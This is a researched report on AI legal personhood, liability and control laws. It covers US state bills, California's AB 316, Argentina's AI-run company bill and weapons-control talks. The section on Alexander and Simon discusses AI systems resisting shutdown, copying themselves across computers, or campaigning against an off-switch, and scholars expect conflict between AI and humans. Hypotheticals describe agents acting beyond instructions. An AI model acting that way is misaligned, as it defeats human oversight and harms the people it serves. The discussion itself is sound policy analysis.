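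Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes people for what systems might do, before any harm has occurred. Other laws do this too, such as bans on possessing explosives, and waiting for harm makes little sense if the harm could be irreversible. But explosives are usually easy to identify, whereas developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. This makes his further point about *recklessness* more serious. The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and in US criminal law a person is reckless if they know of a substantial risk and disregard it. An engineer who suspected that a model might learn to hack, but continued training it, could face prison. Requiring intention would protect that engineer, but it would also give companies a reason to avoid finding out what their models can do.

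### Narrower bans, tests and licences

In November 2026, Casar called for a smaller bill that would ban *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. According to Reason, he said this "skinny bill" would be an important priority for the next Congress and might even attract Republican support. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

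A definition would have to distinguish a system that builds its successor from an assistant that helps a researcher find a programming error. One way would be to require a person's approval before a model starts training a new model or changes its own training. Researchers could still use AI, and a human would oversee the step that worries Casar most. But the ban on a capability would become an oversight requirement, with the familiar risk that the person approves everything.

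A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would first have the Department of Energy evaluate AI for loss of control, use as a weapon and scheming, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by a research institute that warns about superintelligence. Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight within 360 days. The tests could provide a measured level at which an ability becomes dangerous, which the precursor list lacks, but developers could keep building more capable systems in the meantime.

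At the state level, Illinois HB 4980, the Human Control of AI Act, is aimed at developers. New York's A3356, which will lapse if it does not pass by the end of 2026, would introduce licences for high-risk advanced AI. Licensing lets an official allow a hacking tool for a firm that protects hospitals and refuse it to one that cannot keep it secure, whereas a flat ban on the capability treats both firms alike. However, the official has to understand the system and withstand pressure from the applicant. The federal bill combines the two approaches, with charters for companies that build advanced AI and an outright ban on the listed traits.

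*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that a parallel bill in Britain seeks to ban superintelligent AI outright.

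## US state laws that deny AI legal personhood

Four US states have passed laws to keep AI from counting as a legal person: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. The laws concern only whether an AI system can hold rights and duties of its own. They don't restrict what anyone may build or run, so they don't ban AI that can break into computers, as the Sanders bill would, or AI that nobody supervises.

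Legislators in other states have proposed similar laws. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts such bills in twelve states since 2022. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on these bills, the early ones were mostly a reaction to the "rights of nature" movement, which wants the law to treat rivers and other natural objects as persons. Since 2025, the bills have increasingly focused on AI.

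### What the four laws do

A legislature can exclude AI from the definition of "person", forbid officials to recognize it as a person, or declare that it cannot feel anything. These measures have different effects, though press reports tend to treat them as the same.

North Dakota's law only provides a general definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes. The original bill would have prohibited granting personhood, "or any right personhood entails", to AI, animals, inanimate objects, corporations and government bodies, among others. Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that legislators replaced this prohibition with the definition. The prohibition would have threatened companies' status as legal persons, which may be why legislators removed it. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) nevertheless described the enacted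 law as a ban on legal personhood for AI, and later accounts have repeated this.

Tennessee legislators also narrowed SB 837, which originally defined "human being", "life" and "natural person" as well as "person". The version that became law on 28 April 2026 only excludes AI, algorithms, programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the Tennessee Code's definition of "person", according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). The Senate passed the bill by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2.

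The sponsors' press release, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (Tennessee House GOP, 2026), mentions chatbots running for office, robots appointed as chief executives, and teenagers who killed themselves after becoming attached to AI companions. The definition might help with the first two, but it does not protect teenagers, because a chatbot can encourage self-harm without being a legal person.

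A definition of "person" also applies only to statutes that use the word. If a Tennessee statute lets "any person" request a public record, an AI agent cannot request one in its own name, though its user can send the request through it. But judges develop much of the law on contracts and injuries case by case, and a definition for interpreting the state code does not directly bind them there.

Idaho and Utah went further and prohibited recognizing AI as a legal person. The Idaho law, reprinted in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), provides that AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood", without specifying who must not grant it. A saving clause protects companies, towns and other entities that Idaho recognized before 1 July 2022. The clause presumably refers to kinds of entity rather than individual entities, since otherwise the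 legal status of every company founded after that date would be in doubt. A new kind, such as a company with no human members, could not rely on the clause.

Utah's law is more exact about whom it binds. Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any "governmental entity" to grant or recognize legal personhood in AI, and applies the same rule to ten other categories, including land, plants and weather. According to Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (2026), the term covers courts, the Legislature, local councils, and agencies that make rules or decide cases. A later Legislature can repeal the law by an ordinary vote, so in practice the law mainly restrains judges and agencies.

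It is unclear exactly what these laws forbid. The Utah Legislature (2024) defined legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another kind of person, but did not specify whether a single right would be enough. Liebman describes two leading theories that give different answers. On the orthodox theory, anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person, so a judge who let an AI agent own one dollar would have recognized it as a person. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of many rights and duties, so owning a dollar might not be enough. North Dakota abandoned a phrase about "any right" that would have resolved this ambiguity.

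The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that seeks legal rights for animals, has asked a Utah court to strike the law down. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law "vague and unconstitutional on its face".

Idaho's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, summed up his bill as identifying personhood "as a human being, and that's it". Liebman objects that the law has never limited personhood to humans, since companies, ships and towns are legal persons too, and both states kept personhood for companies. The sponsors therefore explained their laws badly, but that doesn't make the laws wrong, because legislatures grant legal personhood for practical reasons.

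Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 in March 2026 for a bill by Representative Cody Maynard to deny AI legal personhood, but the bill died in the Senate and Maynard plans to return to the idea, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

The table compares the four laws with Ohio's HB 469, the broadest of the bills.

| Text | Status | Leaves AI out of "person" | Forbids recognizing AI as a person | Declares AI nonsentient |
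|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Law | No | Yes, without naming who is bound | No |
| North Dakota, 2023 | Law | Yes | No | No |
| Utah, 2024 | Law, challenged in court | No | Yes, for courts, legislatures and agencies | No |
| Tennessee SB 837, 2026 | Law | Yes | No | No |
| Ohio HB 469 | Bill | Yes | Yes, without naming who is bound | Yes |

### Ohio's HB 469, clause by clause

Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the bill on 23 September 2025. It was still pending in June 2026 and will lapse unless it passes by the end of that year, when the legislature's two-year session ends. Claggett wants to stop people from pleading "it wasn't me, the AI did it", according to AI Humanist's *What is a person?*.

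Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, including by "rules-based logic". This definition seems to cover even a chess program from the 1980s.

The *personhood* clause declares the agent nonsentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state". Nobody may grant it any form of legal personhood or consider it conscious. The clause would not affect the bakery, because it never considered its purchasing software sentient.

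The *marriage* clause voids any marriage or similar union between an AI system and a human, or between two AI systems.

The clause on *management posts* bars an AI system from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, and voids any such appointment. The bakery could not make the agent its head of purchasing, but it could appoint a person who approves all the agent's proposed orders without reading them. The clause regulates who holds the title, and the bill sets no standard for how much of the decision-making that person must do.

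The *property* clause bars AI systems from owning anything and assigns whatever they produce to "the person responsible" for their development, deployment or operation. Different people may be responsible for each. If a bakery uses a software company's AI agent and the agent devises a profitable recipe, the clause does not establish whether the recipe belongs to the bakery, which deployed the system, or the software company, which developed it.

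Now suppose the agent switches to a cheaper flour that contains traces of nuts, and a customer has an allergic reaction. The *liability* clause makes any direct or indirect harm the responsibility of "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI". It does not mention fault, so the bakery might have to pay even if it had been careful. But another clause requires owners to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over systems that could affect welfare, property or safety, and failure to supervise may amount to negligence. This second clause would add little if owners were liable regardless of fault, so a court might read the two together and require some fault.

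The software company appears better protected. Developers and manufacturers may be liable if a defect in design, construction or instructions caused the harm, but not solely because a user misused the system. However, the bill defines an "owner" as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" or otherwise has authority over a system. A developer creates the system, so it is also an owner, and the customer could try to sue it under the harsher rule. The drafting is loose elsewhere too. Strohacker (2025) notes in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for Ohio's legislative research office, that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term.

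The rest of the bill deals with safety and attempts to evade liability. Owners and developers must report serious incidents, and calling a system "aligned" does not by itself reduce anyone's liability. To hold a parent company liable, an injured customer must show, for example, that it deliberately left a subsidiary with too little money to pay damages. Even without AI personhood, a firm can try to shield itself from liability by setting up an underfunded subsidiary.

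### Responsibility without personhood: California's AB 316

California's AB 316 deals with Claggett's worry in one provision, without mentioning personhood. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defense in a civil lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make anyone liable without fault. Defendants may still contest causation, foreseeability and others' share of the fault, as Hancock (2026) explains in *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*.

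Suppose a property manager in a California ski town lets an AI agent control the heating in forty flats. To save gas, the agent turns off the heating in one flat while the tenant is away, though nobody suggested it. The pipes freeze and burst, the water ruins belongings worth $18,000, and the tenant sues.

AB 316 prevents the manager from arguing that the agent decided this on its own. The manager can still dispute causation by arguing that a power cut would have frozen the pipes anyway, or foreseeability by arguing that no reasonable manager could have expected the agent to touch the heating. If both arguments fail, the manager may show that the tenant ignored a request to leave the taps dripping. If the court assigns the tenant 20% of the fault, the manager owes $14,400.

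This case does not depend on whether the agent is a person. AB 316 would stop the manager from using the agent's independence as a defence even if the agent were a person with its own bank account. Tennessee's definition of "person" would not by itself stop a manager there from arguing that the agent had acted alone.

The protection is limited because the manager can recast much of the barred defence as an argument that the harm was unforeseeable. But that argument requires evidence about the manager's own conduct, such as whether anyone tested the agent or read the supplier's warnings.

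It is also doubtful that people needed much protection. Hancock's example of the barred defence comes from Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 without any such statute. Hancock thinks AB 316 makes explicit what courts would probably have decided anyway.

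Supporters of laws denying AI personhood worry about what would happen if AI became a legal person. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the law professor Sital Kalantry explains that if a self-driving car were a person, someone it injured might be unable to hold the manufacturer liable. Another law professor, Michael Froomkin, shares the concern but thinks it is a more immediate problem that some states have not settled whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because the liability rules for the two differ greatly. A law settling that question would help people who are suing chatbot companies now.

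Kentucky may extend the approach to criminal law. In September 2026 Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, proposed a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Someone who tells an agent to empty a stranger's bank account is already guilty of theft or fraud, whatever the agent's legal status. The difficult case is a user who asks an agent to "raise some money" and finds that it has committed fraud. The bill will change little for such users if it keeps the usual requirement of intention or knowledge. If it drops that requirement, they could be convicted of a crime they neither wanted nor expected.

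### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

By contrast, in a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to examine a long-term option to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. This was one of several suggested ways of compensating people harmed by robots. Others were compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

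Members of parliament feared that as robots learned and acted more independently, an injured person might be unable to trace the harm to anyone's mistake. Electronic personhood was meant to give the victim a definite party to claim against, and had little to do with machines deserving rights. But a robot can pay only with money that somebody has set aside for it, and an insurer or fund can pay the victim directly without the robot being a person.

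In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against the proposal. They argued that it overestimated what robots could do and that manufacturers could use it to escape responsibility. The Commission did not take up the proposal. In October 2020 the Parliament changed course. In a resolution on liability for AI, it stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience, and proposed making the operators of high-risk systems liable even when they were not at fault.

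### Hoel and Aguirre's case against personhood

*The Rights Monster* (2026), by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, makes a much broader case for refusing AI personhood. It considers both ways AI could become a person. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

Hoel and Aguirre first ask whether AI deserves the rights of a natural person. They argue that it would need a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes good and bad experiences, because human personhood rests on one. They think today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture. They also argue that any consciousness these networks did have would be the wrong kind, because frontier systems increasingly operate as swarms, in which it is hard to identify one enduring subject.

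The swarm argument is useful because it does not depend on whether machines can feel. If a company runs a million copies of a model for a few minutes each, it is unclear whether a right to life would belong to the model, to each copy or to the character they all play. But the argument is about current systems, and it might not apply to a robot with a single body and its own continuous memory. Hoel and Aguirre do not rule out artificial consciousness.

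They then consider the practical kind of personhood that companies have. They expect it to start a slippery slope, because people see an AI as human more easily than they do a company, and an AI can argue for its own rights. Hoel (2026) summarizes the paper in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* and adds that AI systems with the vote could soon outnumber humans because they can be copied.

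Companies have been legal persons for centuries and still cannot vote, so the voting example is weaker evidence of a slippery slope than it seems. A legislature can grant the right to hold property without granting the right to vote. The slippery slope argument holds only if granting the first right makes the next one harder to refuse. Hoel's better evidence for this is that companies have gradually acquired many of the rights that people have, including the right to spend money on influencing elections.

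An AI that runs a company could use the company's rights without being a legal person, and Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring such an entity. The Idaho and Utah laws may not prevent this, because the company would be the legal person and the AI would only act for it. Ohio's ban on AI managers comes closer to preventing it, and Hoel and Aguirre's recommendations come closer still. They want natural persons to control AI systems, a register of those systems, and decisions that people can read in court. They also recommend building networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying them personhood does not wrong them.

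### Rost's objection: no way to reopen the question

Tony Rost, director of the organisation The Harder Problem, accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, he objects that the laws treat future systems the same way. The laws have no sunset clauses, which would make them expire unless renewed, and they don't provide for a scientific review. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

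He proposes two remedies. A law could expire after ten years, or it could require a review if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reports that the evidence has materially changed. Britain took a similar approach to animals by setting up a standing committee that advises Parliament on their sentience.

Rost exaggerates when he writes that every such law closes the question permanently, because legislators can repeal any of them by majority vote. A sunset clause would require a ban's defenders to win a vote to keep it, rather than leaving supporters of AI rights to win a vote to remove it. Letting a ban lapse would do little harm at first, since software was not a legal person before these laws either, but courts would again be free to consider the question.

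His objection is much stronger against Ohio's bill than against the laws in force. Tennessee's definition contains no claim about what machines experience, and legislators could keep it even if they came to believe that AI could suffer, just as they protect animals from cruelty without making them persons. Ohio's bill would declare AI nonsentient, a factual claim that research could prove wrong. The declaration also adds nothing to the rules on who pays for harm. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, the bill's sponsor answered "imago dei", the belief that humans bear God's image, and no scientific review could change a view held on those grounds.

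Rost also fears that such laws will discourage research, and compares them to a 1996 restriction on federal funding for gun control advocacy, after which money for research on gun violence fell by 96%. He concedes that the mechanism is different. Gun violence researchers depended on the agency whose funding Congress had restricted, but none of the AI bills restricts research money.

### Alexander and Simon: rights with an off-switch

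Hoel and Aguirre argue that giving AI rights means losing human control. Two pairs of scholars reply that rights could make AI safer. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect human-level systems to pursue goals that people do not want, which would put them in a strategic conflict with humans that could turn violent. They propose giving AI systems rights like those of companies, so that the systems stand to gain from trading with humans and to lose from fighting them.

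Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, go further and consider AI systems with the rights of natural persons. They do not think current systems qualify, and they do not advocate building any that would. They ask whether the law could still require an off-switch if such systems existed, and argue that it could:

1. The problem arises only for natural persons. The state can already dissolve a company, so an AI with a company's status would have no strong claim to continue existing.
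2. An AI that was a natural person would plausibly have a right to continued existence, comparable to the human right to life.
3. A *kill-switch*, which deletes the system, would violate that right. An *off-switch* stops the system but preserves its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and its current state, so that it can resume later. This restricts only its liberty.
4. The law already restricts human liberty to protect the public, for instance through quarantine and involuntary commitment to a hospital, provided that the authorities follow a fair procedure.

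Under their procedure, a specialised monitoring AI without personhood would suspend a system as soon as it showed defined signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. Because the suspended system would be unconscious, an agent it had chosen in advance would speak for it. Further reviews would follow at fixed intervals, and the government might have to justify each extension of the suspension, perhaps by showing that no new technique could make the system safe.

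The distinction between suspension and deletion is sound. It has no close human equivalent, because a suspended program, unlike a prisoner, doesn't lose years of life. Anthropic has already committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Suspending a system before its hearing also answers the fear that a dangerous system would keep running during legal proceedings.

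Part of the compatibility comes from the definitions, however. Alexander and Simon would require robust moral behaviour for personhood, so a plainly dangerous system would have no rights to balance. Their procedure matters for a system that seemed safe when it gained its rights but turned out not to be. It also works best for a system that exists in one place. If an AI has copied itself to a thousand computers, switching off the original protects nobody, and the board would have to decide whether the copies were one person or many.

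The two authors accept that a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion. If nobody learns to make a suspended system safe, the government must either keep it off indefinitely, which violates the right, or restart it and accept the danger. They also acknowledge that detaining someone because of a predicted risk is controversial, and that some risk would remain whenever a suspended system returned.

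They also argue that a guaranteed right to be switched back on would make a capable system less inclined to resist being switched off. That is plausible if the system wants to continue existing and believes the promise. But a system that wants to finish a task that can't wait would still lose by being suspended. Hoel and Aguirre could add that an AI person with lawyers and money might campaign to abolish the off-switch, which the procedure does not prevent.

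## Argentina's bill to allow companies run by AI

On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would let companies operate with AI agents in place of employees. The law firm Marval, in *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, describes this as part of a wider rewrite of company law that gives shareholders more freedom to set their own rules. The bill does not make any AI system a legal person, but it still raises the question of AI personhood because a company is already a legal person, whoever or whatever makes its decisions.

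If a company manages the heating in rented buildings and lets an AI agent make every decision, the company still owes the gas bill and owns any profit, so the agent hardly needs rights of its own. The same is true of the machine-run companies that Hoel and Aguirre discuss.

### Software-run companies under existing law

Company directors can already follow a program's advice on almost every question, provided that they answer for the results. Removing the humans altogether is harder. In the mid-2010s the American law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way to do it with a limited liability company (LLC), a US business form whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules themselves:

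1. A person founds an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The founder withdraws, which leaves a company with no members and the program in control.

The third step is the doubtful one, because a model statute that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, but other scholars doubt that courts would allow it.

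Wyoming was more cautious when it recognized the *decentralized autonomous organization* (DAO) as a kind of LLC in 2021. A DAO's members usually hold digital tokens. Its rules run as programs, called smart contracts, on a blockchain, which is a shared record that no single member can rewrite. As passed, the law let founders hand management to a smart contract only if someone could still update the contract.

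Argentine law does not currently allow Bayern's third step. According to the business newspaper El Cronista, a company must have persons, either humans or legal persons that humans represent.

### What the bill says

The government's bill, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), would create two forms of company. Under Article 14, an *automated company* is a company of any type that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its bylaws and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. If its systems cause harm, it pays from its own assets.

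The DAO would be a separate type of company that is wholly or partly autonomous and runs by a set of technical and governance rules called a protocol. A company that uses a blockchain only to keep its records would not qualify.

Both forms still need people, or at least other companies:

| Role | Who may fill it | What the holder answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Member (owner) of an automated company | A human or a company | Normally only the contribution promised |
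| Administrator of an automated company | A human, or a company that names one human to do the job | Harm caused through fault or intent |
| Legal representative of a DAO | A human | Harm from intent, abuse of powers, or breach of the law, the bylaws or instructions |
| Promoter of a DAO, who signs its founding document | A "person", which probably includes a company | The debts of founding and registering it, without limit, until registration |
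| Compliance officer of a DAO, if it must register under money-laundering rules | One of its legal representatives | The same as a legal representative |

A company can have an administrator and still claim to need no employees, because the bill does not presume that administrators are employed. Article 102 lets administrators use AI to make decisions, but they remain liable and must configure and supervise the system and its results. This puts a human on the loop, but the article does not specify how closely the administrator must supervise. If the heating agent lets a building's pipes freeze, a tenant can recover more than the company's own assets only by showing that the administrator was at fault.

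The promoter's unlimited liability lasts only until the DAO is registered. A promoter might owe money to the notary and the programmers who set up the DAO, but once the DAO is registered, it takes over those debts and the promoter is free of them. If the DAO loses its customers' savings a year later, the promoter owes them nothing under this rule.

The DAO's legal representative stays in office but acts for it only where an act requires a human. The bill does not list carelessness alone among the things the representative is liable for. Article 102's duty to supervise might fill this gap, but the general rules apply to DAOs only where they are compatible with that type of company. A DAO may therefore have a human representative without anyone having a clear duty to supervise what it does.

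### Milei's case and the objections

President Javier Milei and Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, defended the plan in the Financial Times in June. They compared it to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which they credited with introducing the limited liability company. According to AgendAR's *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (2026), they also promised to keep AI unregulated and wanted a competitive tax regime for the industry. AgendAR traces the bill to an academic work by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic.

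The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that Milei presented the new companies as ones in which human shareholders are optional. The bill supports this only in a limited sense. Its first article requires one or more persons to contribute to the company. Those persons can be companies, and one single-member company may own another, so the nearest human owner could be several companies away. However, the bill has no equivalent of Bayern's arrangement, in which the founder withdraws and leaves the company without members.

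The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that a company without a clearly accountable human creates the liability gap that corporate law exists to prevent. He also used Milei's comparison to the Dutch East India Company as a warning. The company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, built the colonial city of Batavia there, and ruled the region as a private empire. Harari warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia".

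Harari's first point is stronger against the DAO than against the automated company, whose administrators at least have a duty to supervise. The historical point is more about power than liability, since the East India Company had many accountable people who did not stop it.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. The bill is arguably consistent with this view, since it treats an agent as something that a company uses and pays for. The lawyer Mauricio París makes a related objection in *Milei's proposal for companies without human staff* (2026), where he calls it a "surrender of the law to technology" to grant full personality to entities that lack consciousness and morality. Companies have never been conscious, but ordinary ones act through people who have consciences and can go to prison. According to The Next Web, critics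 say the threat of prosecution does little to deter an algorithm.

Milei replied that a defined legal category would make AI-run entities easier to regulate, because officials would deal with a named structure instead of unaccountable software. This argument has some merit, since an official investigating the frozen pipes could look up the company, see from its name that it is automated, and find its administrator in the public register. A DAO would also have to keep every share linked to an identified holder.

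A name is less useful, though, if officials have few rules to enforce, and Milei wants AI itself to remain unregulated. The bill also forbids public registries from adding their own conditions, and officials would need a court order to inspect trade secrets in a DAO's protocol. The new category also would not cover operators who choose not to register.

Sturzenegger has been more modest about the plan than Milei has. "Will this work? We don't know," he told the Senate, and added that it was worth trying, according to the trade publication Convergencialatina.

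### The change announced in August

The Senate's committee on general legislation first heard the government's case for the bill on 24 June and ended the session without issuing a report, according to Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. The newspaper La Nación reported that the governing party revived the shelved bill on 11 August (Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*). News came nine days later that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, had announced a concession requiring automated companies to have a responsible person. The bill was still in committee on 2 October.

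Bullrich's explanation leaves unclear whether the responsible person must be human. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) quotes her as wanting much firmer responsibility "con responsables físicos", meaning natural persons. It also reports her as saying that the administration should include at least one legal person, which could be a company, competent to control the automated systems.

The original bill had already ruled out a fully automated company with no human participation, because it required automated companies to have an administrator and required any company in that role to name a human. El Día concludes that the change rules this out, but the new part seems to be a competence requirement. That requirement could matter if the law defined competence, for example by requiring the administrator to show that it can stop the system and trace the system's decisions.

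If a company may serve as administrator, an injured tenant gains a second defendant, but that defendant might have almost no money, because Article 30 lets members set a company's capital as they please. The administrator could also be an automated company, since Article 92 bars DAOs from administering other companies but does not mention automated companies. There would still be one named human, but the administrator could replace that person at any time without giving the managed company a reason. The tenant could try to sue that person but would have to prove fault.

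A separate bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would close more of these gaps. Every automated company would need a human compliance officer who lives in Argentina and is responsible for ensuring that the system operates lawfully. If the post stayed vacant for 30 days, the bill would suspend limited liability for debts that arise during the vacancy, and administrators and members who tolerated the vacancy would owe those debts personally. This would give owners a reason to keep the post filled, but it would not ensure that the officer pays attention. The company would also have to keep records from which a court could reconstruct important automated decisions.

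### Zucca's argument: many small companies, one model

Even a company with a diligent human administrator may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank asks when owners and developers would still take enough care despite this risk, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats personhood for AI entities as a grant of limited liability. The same reasoning applies to companies run by AI, because limited liability protects their owners in the same way.

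In a hypothetical example, an AI agent manages the heating in 100 buildings. Each building has a 1% chance per year of a flood that does $500,000 of damage, so the average total harm is $500,000 a year. Better testing would cost $100,000 a year and halve the number of floods. It is worth buying because it prevents $250,000 of harm a year.

If one company with $1 million runs all the buildings, it can pay for two floods a year, so it bears most of the cost of the harm. Testing saves it roughly $200,000 a year in compensation, so it pays for the testing.

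Now the owner splits the business into 100 companies, each with one building and $10,000. The total capital is still $1 million, but a flood costs the owner at most $10,000, and the victims bear the other $490,000. Testing would save the owner only about $5,000 a year, so the owner doesn't buy it. A rule that every company must hold $10,000 wouldn't change this, because each company already does.

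Somewhat larger companies would hardly help. If the owner had 20 companies, each holding five buildings and $50,000, testing would still save the owner only about $25,000. This illustrates Zucca's claim that even entities of a few units keep most of the liability shield.

Owners have long split businesses in this way. In a well-known New York case from the 1960s, a taxi owner put two cabs into each of ten companies. According to Zucca, the difference now is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, whereas a human business that splits up usually needs more managers and paperwork.

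All 100 heating companies probably also run the same model. Suppose that once in 250 years, on average, a faulty update turns off the heating everywhere on the same cold night, causing $50 million in damage when the companies have $1 million between them. Insurance works well for scattered floods because premiums from many buildings pay for the few that flood each year, but it works badly when all the losses come at once. The average cost of the heating failure is only $200,000 a year, and ten years of premiums at that rate would raise $2 million of the $50 million needed.

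The heating companies can do little about a faulty update, so prevention depends on the developer's incentives. Zucca argues that under current liability rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. He compares this to securitization, in which a bank bundles loans and sells them to investors but is required to keep at least 5% of the risk. If the developer kept 5% of the $49 million that the companies cannot pay, it would lose $2.45 million once in 250 years, or an average of about $10,000 a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $100,000 a year to prevent the fault, even though the fault costs victims about twice that.

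Zucca concludes that the developer would have to bear nearly all of the unpaid loss, or the full harm if nobody can observe its safety work. Capital rules borrowed from insurance would not be enough, because they typically require a firm to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200, and the faulty update is rarer than that. The developer could comply without setting aside any money for such a failure or making it less likely.

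Zucca proposes adding up liability across companies under common control, making developers liable for defects in their models, and requiring developers to hold capital for such claims. The Argentine bill's provisions on AI do not mention developers. The bill also makes it easy to split a business into several companies, with freely chosen capital and registration within 24 hours for simplified companies. A court could disregard the separate legal status of a company used to frustrate other people's rights, even without proof of fraud, but under Article 3 it must do so sparingly and only for the case before it. The lower house's bill would require automated companies above a certain volume of business or level of risk to carry insurance. Unless regulators apply that threshold to the whole group, an owner could avoid the insurance by splitting the business again.

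## Human judgment over weapons and nuclear launch

Governments and campaigners have argued more about what a human must decide before an autonomous weapon fires than about who pays for its errors, because compensation is a poor remedy when a weapon kills the wrong people. Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". The US Defense Department instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can allow a weapon to fire many times without anyone approving any individual shot.

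### How "meaningful human control" reached the UN

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on UK policy. The group is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. It wanted human control over each individual attack. It later explained that this ruled out machines that apply force with no human control, and also people who press "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without knowing what is going on. The word "meaningful" is there to exclude the second case.

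Article 36 left states to negotiate what the phrase required, and philosophers later proposed tracking and tracing as its conditions. Also in 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block any decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether it would be binding, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft, the "rolling text", from session to session.

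The drafts replaced "meaningful" with "context-appropriate". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version prohibits using systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The new wording allows for the different arrangements that a mine-clearing robot and an armed drone over a city need. It also raised the question of whether people can exercise this control indirectly, before the system selects and attacks a target. The chair put that question to delegations in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

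Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, kept to the older phrase "meaningful human control". It told the experts in March that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without such control over it.

### The dispute over one adjective

At the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, contains the delegates' reasons for and against the change.

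Israel welcomed the change. Its delegate argued that the old phrase suggested humans must control the weapon while it operates, although people can also exercise judgment by designing a system, setting its limits, planning its mission and deciding to switch it on. The United Kingdom also supported the new order, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon lawful. Pakistan replied that if "human" describes only "judgment", a reader could conclude that a machine may control itself. Norway, which regarded even "human judgment and control" as a major concession, would accept the new order only if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance.

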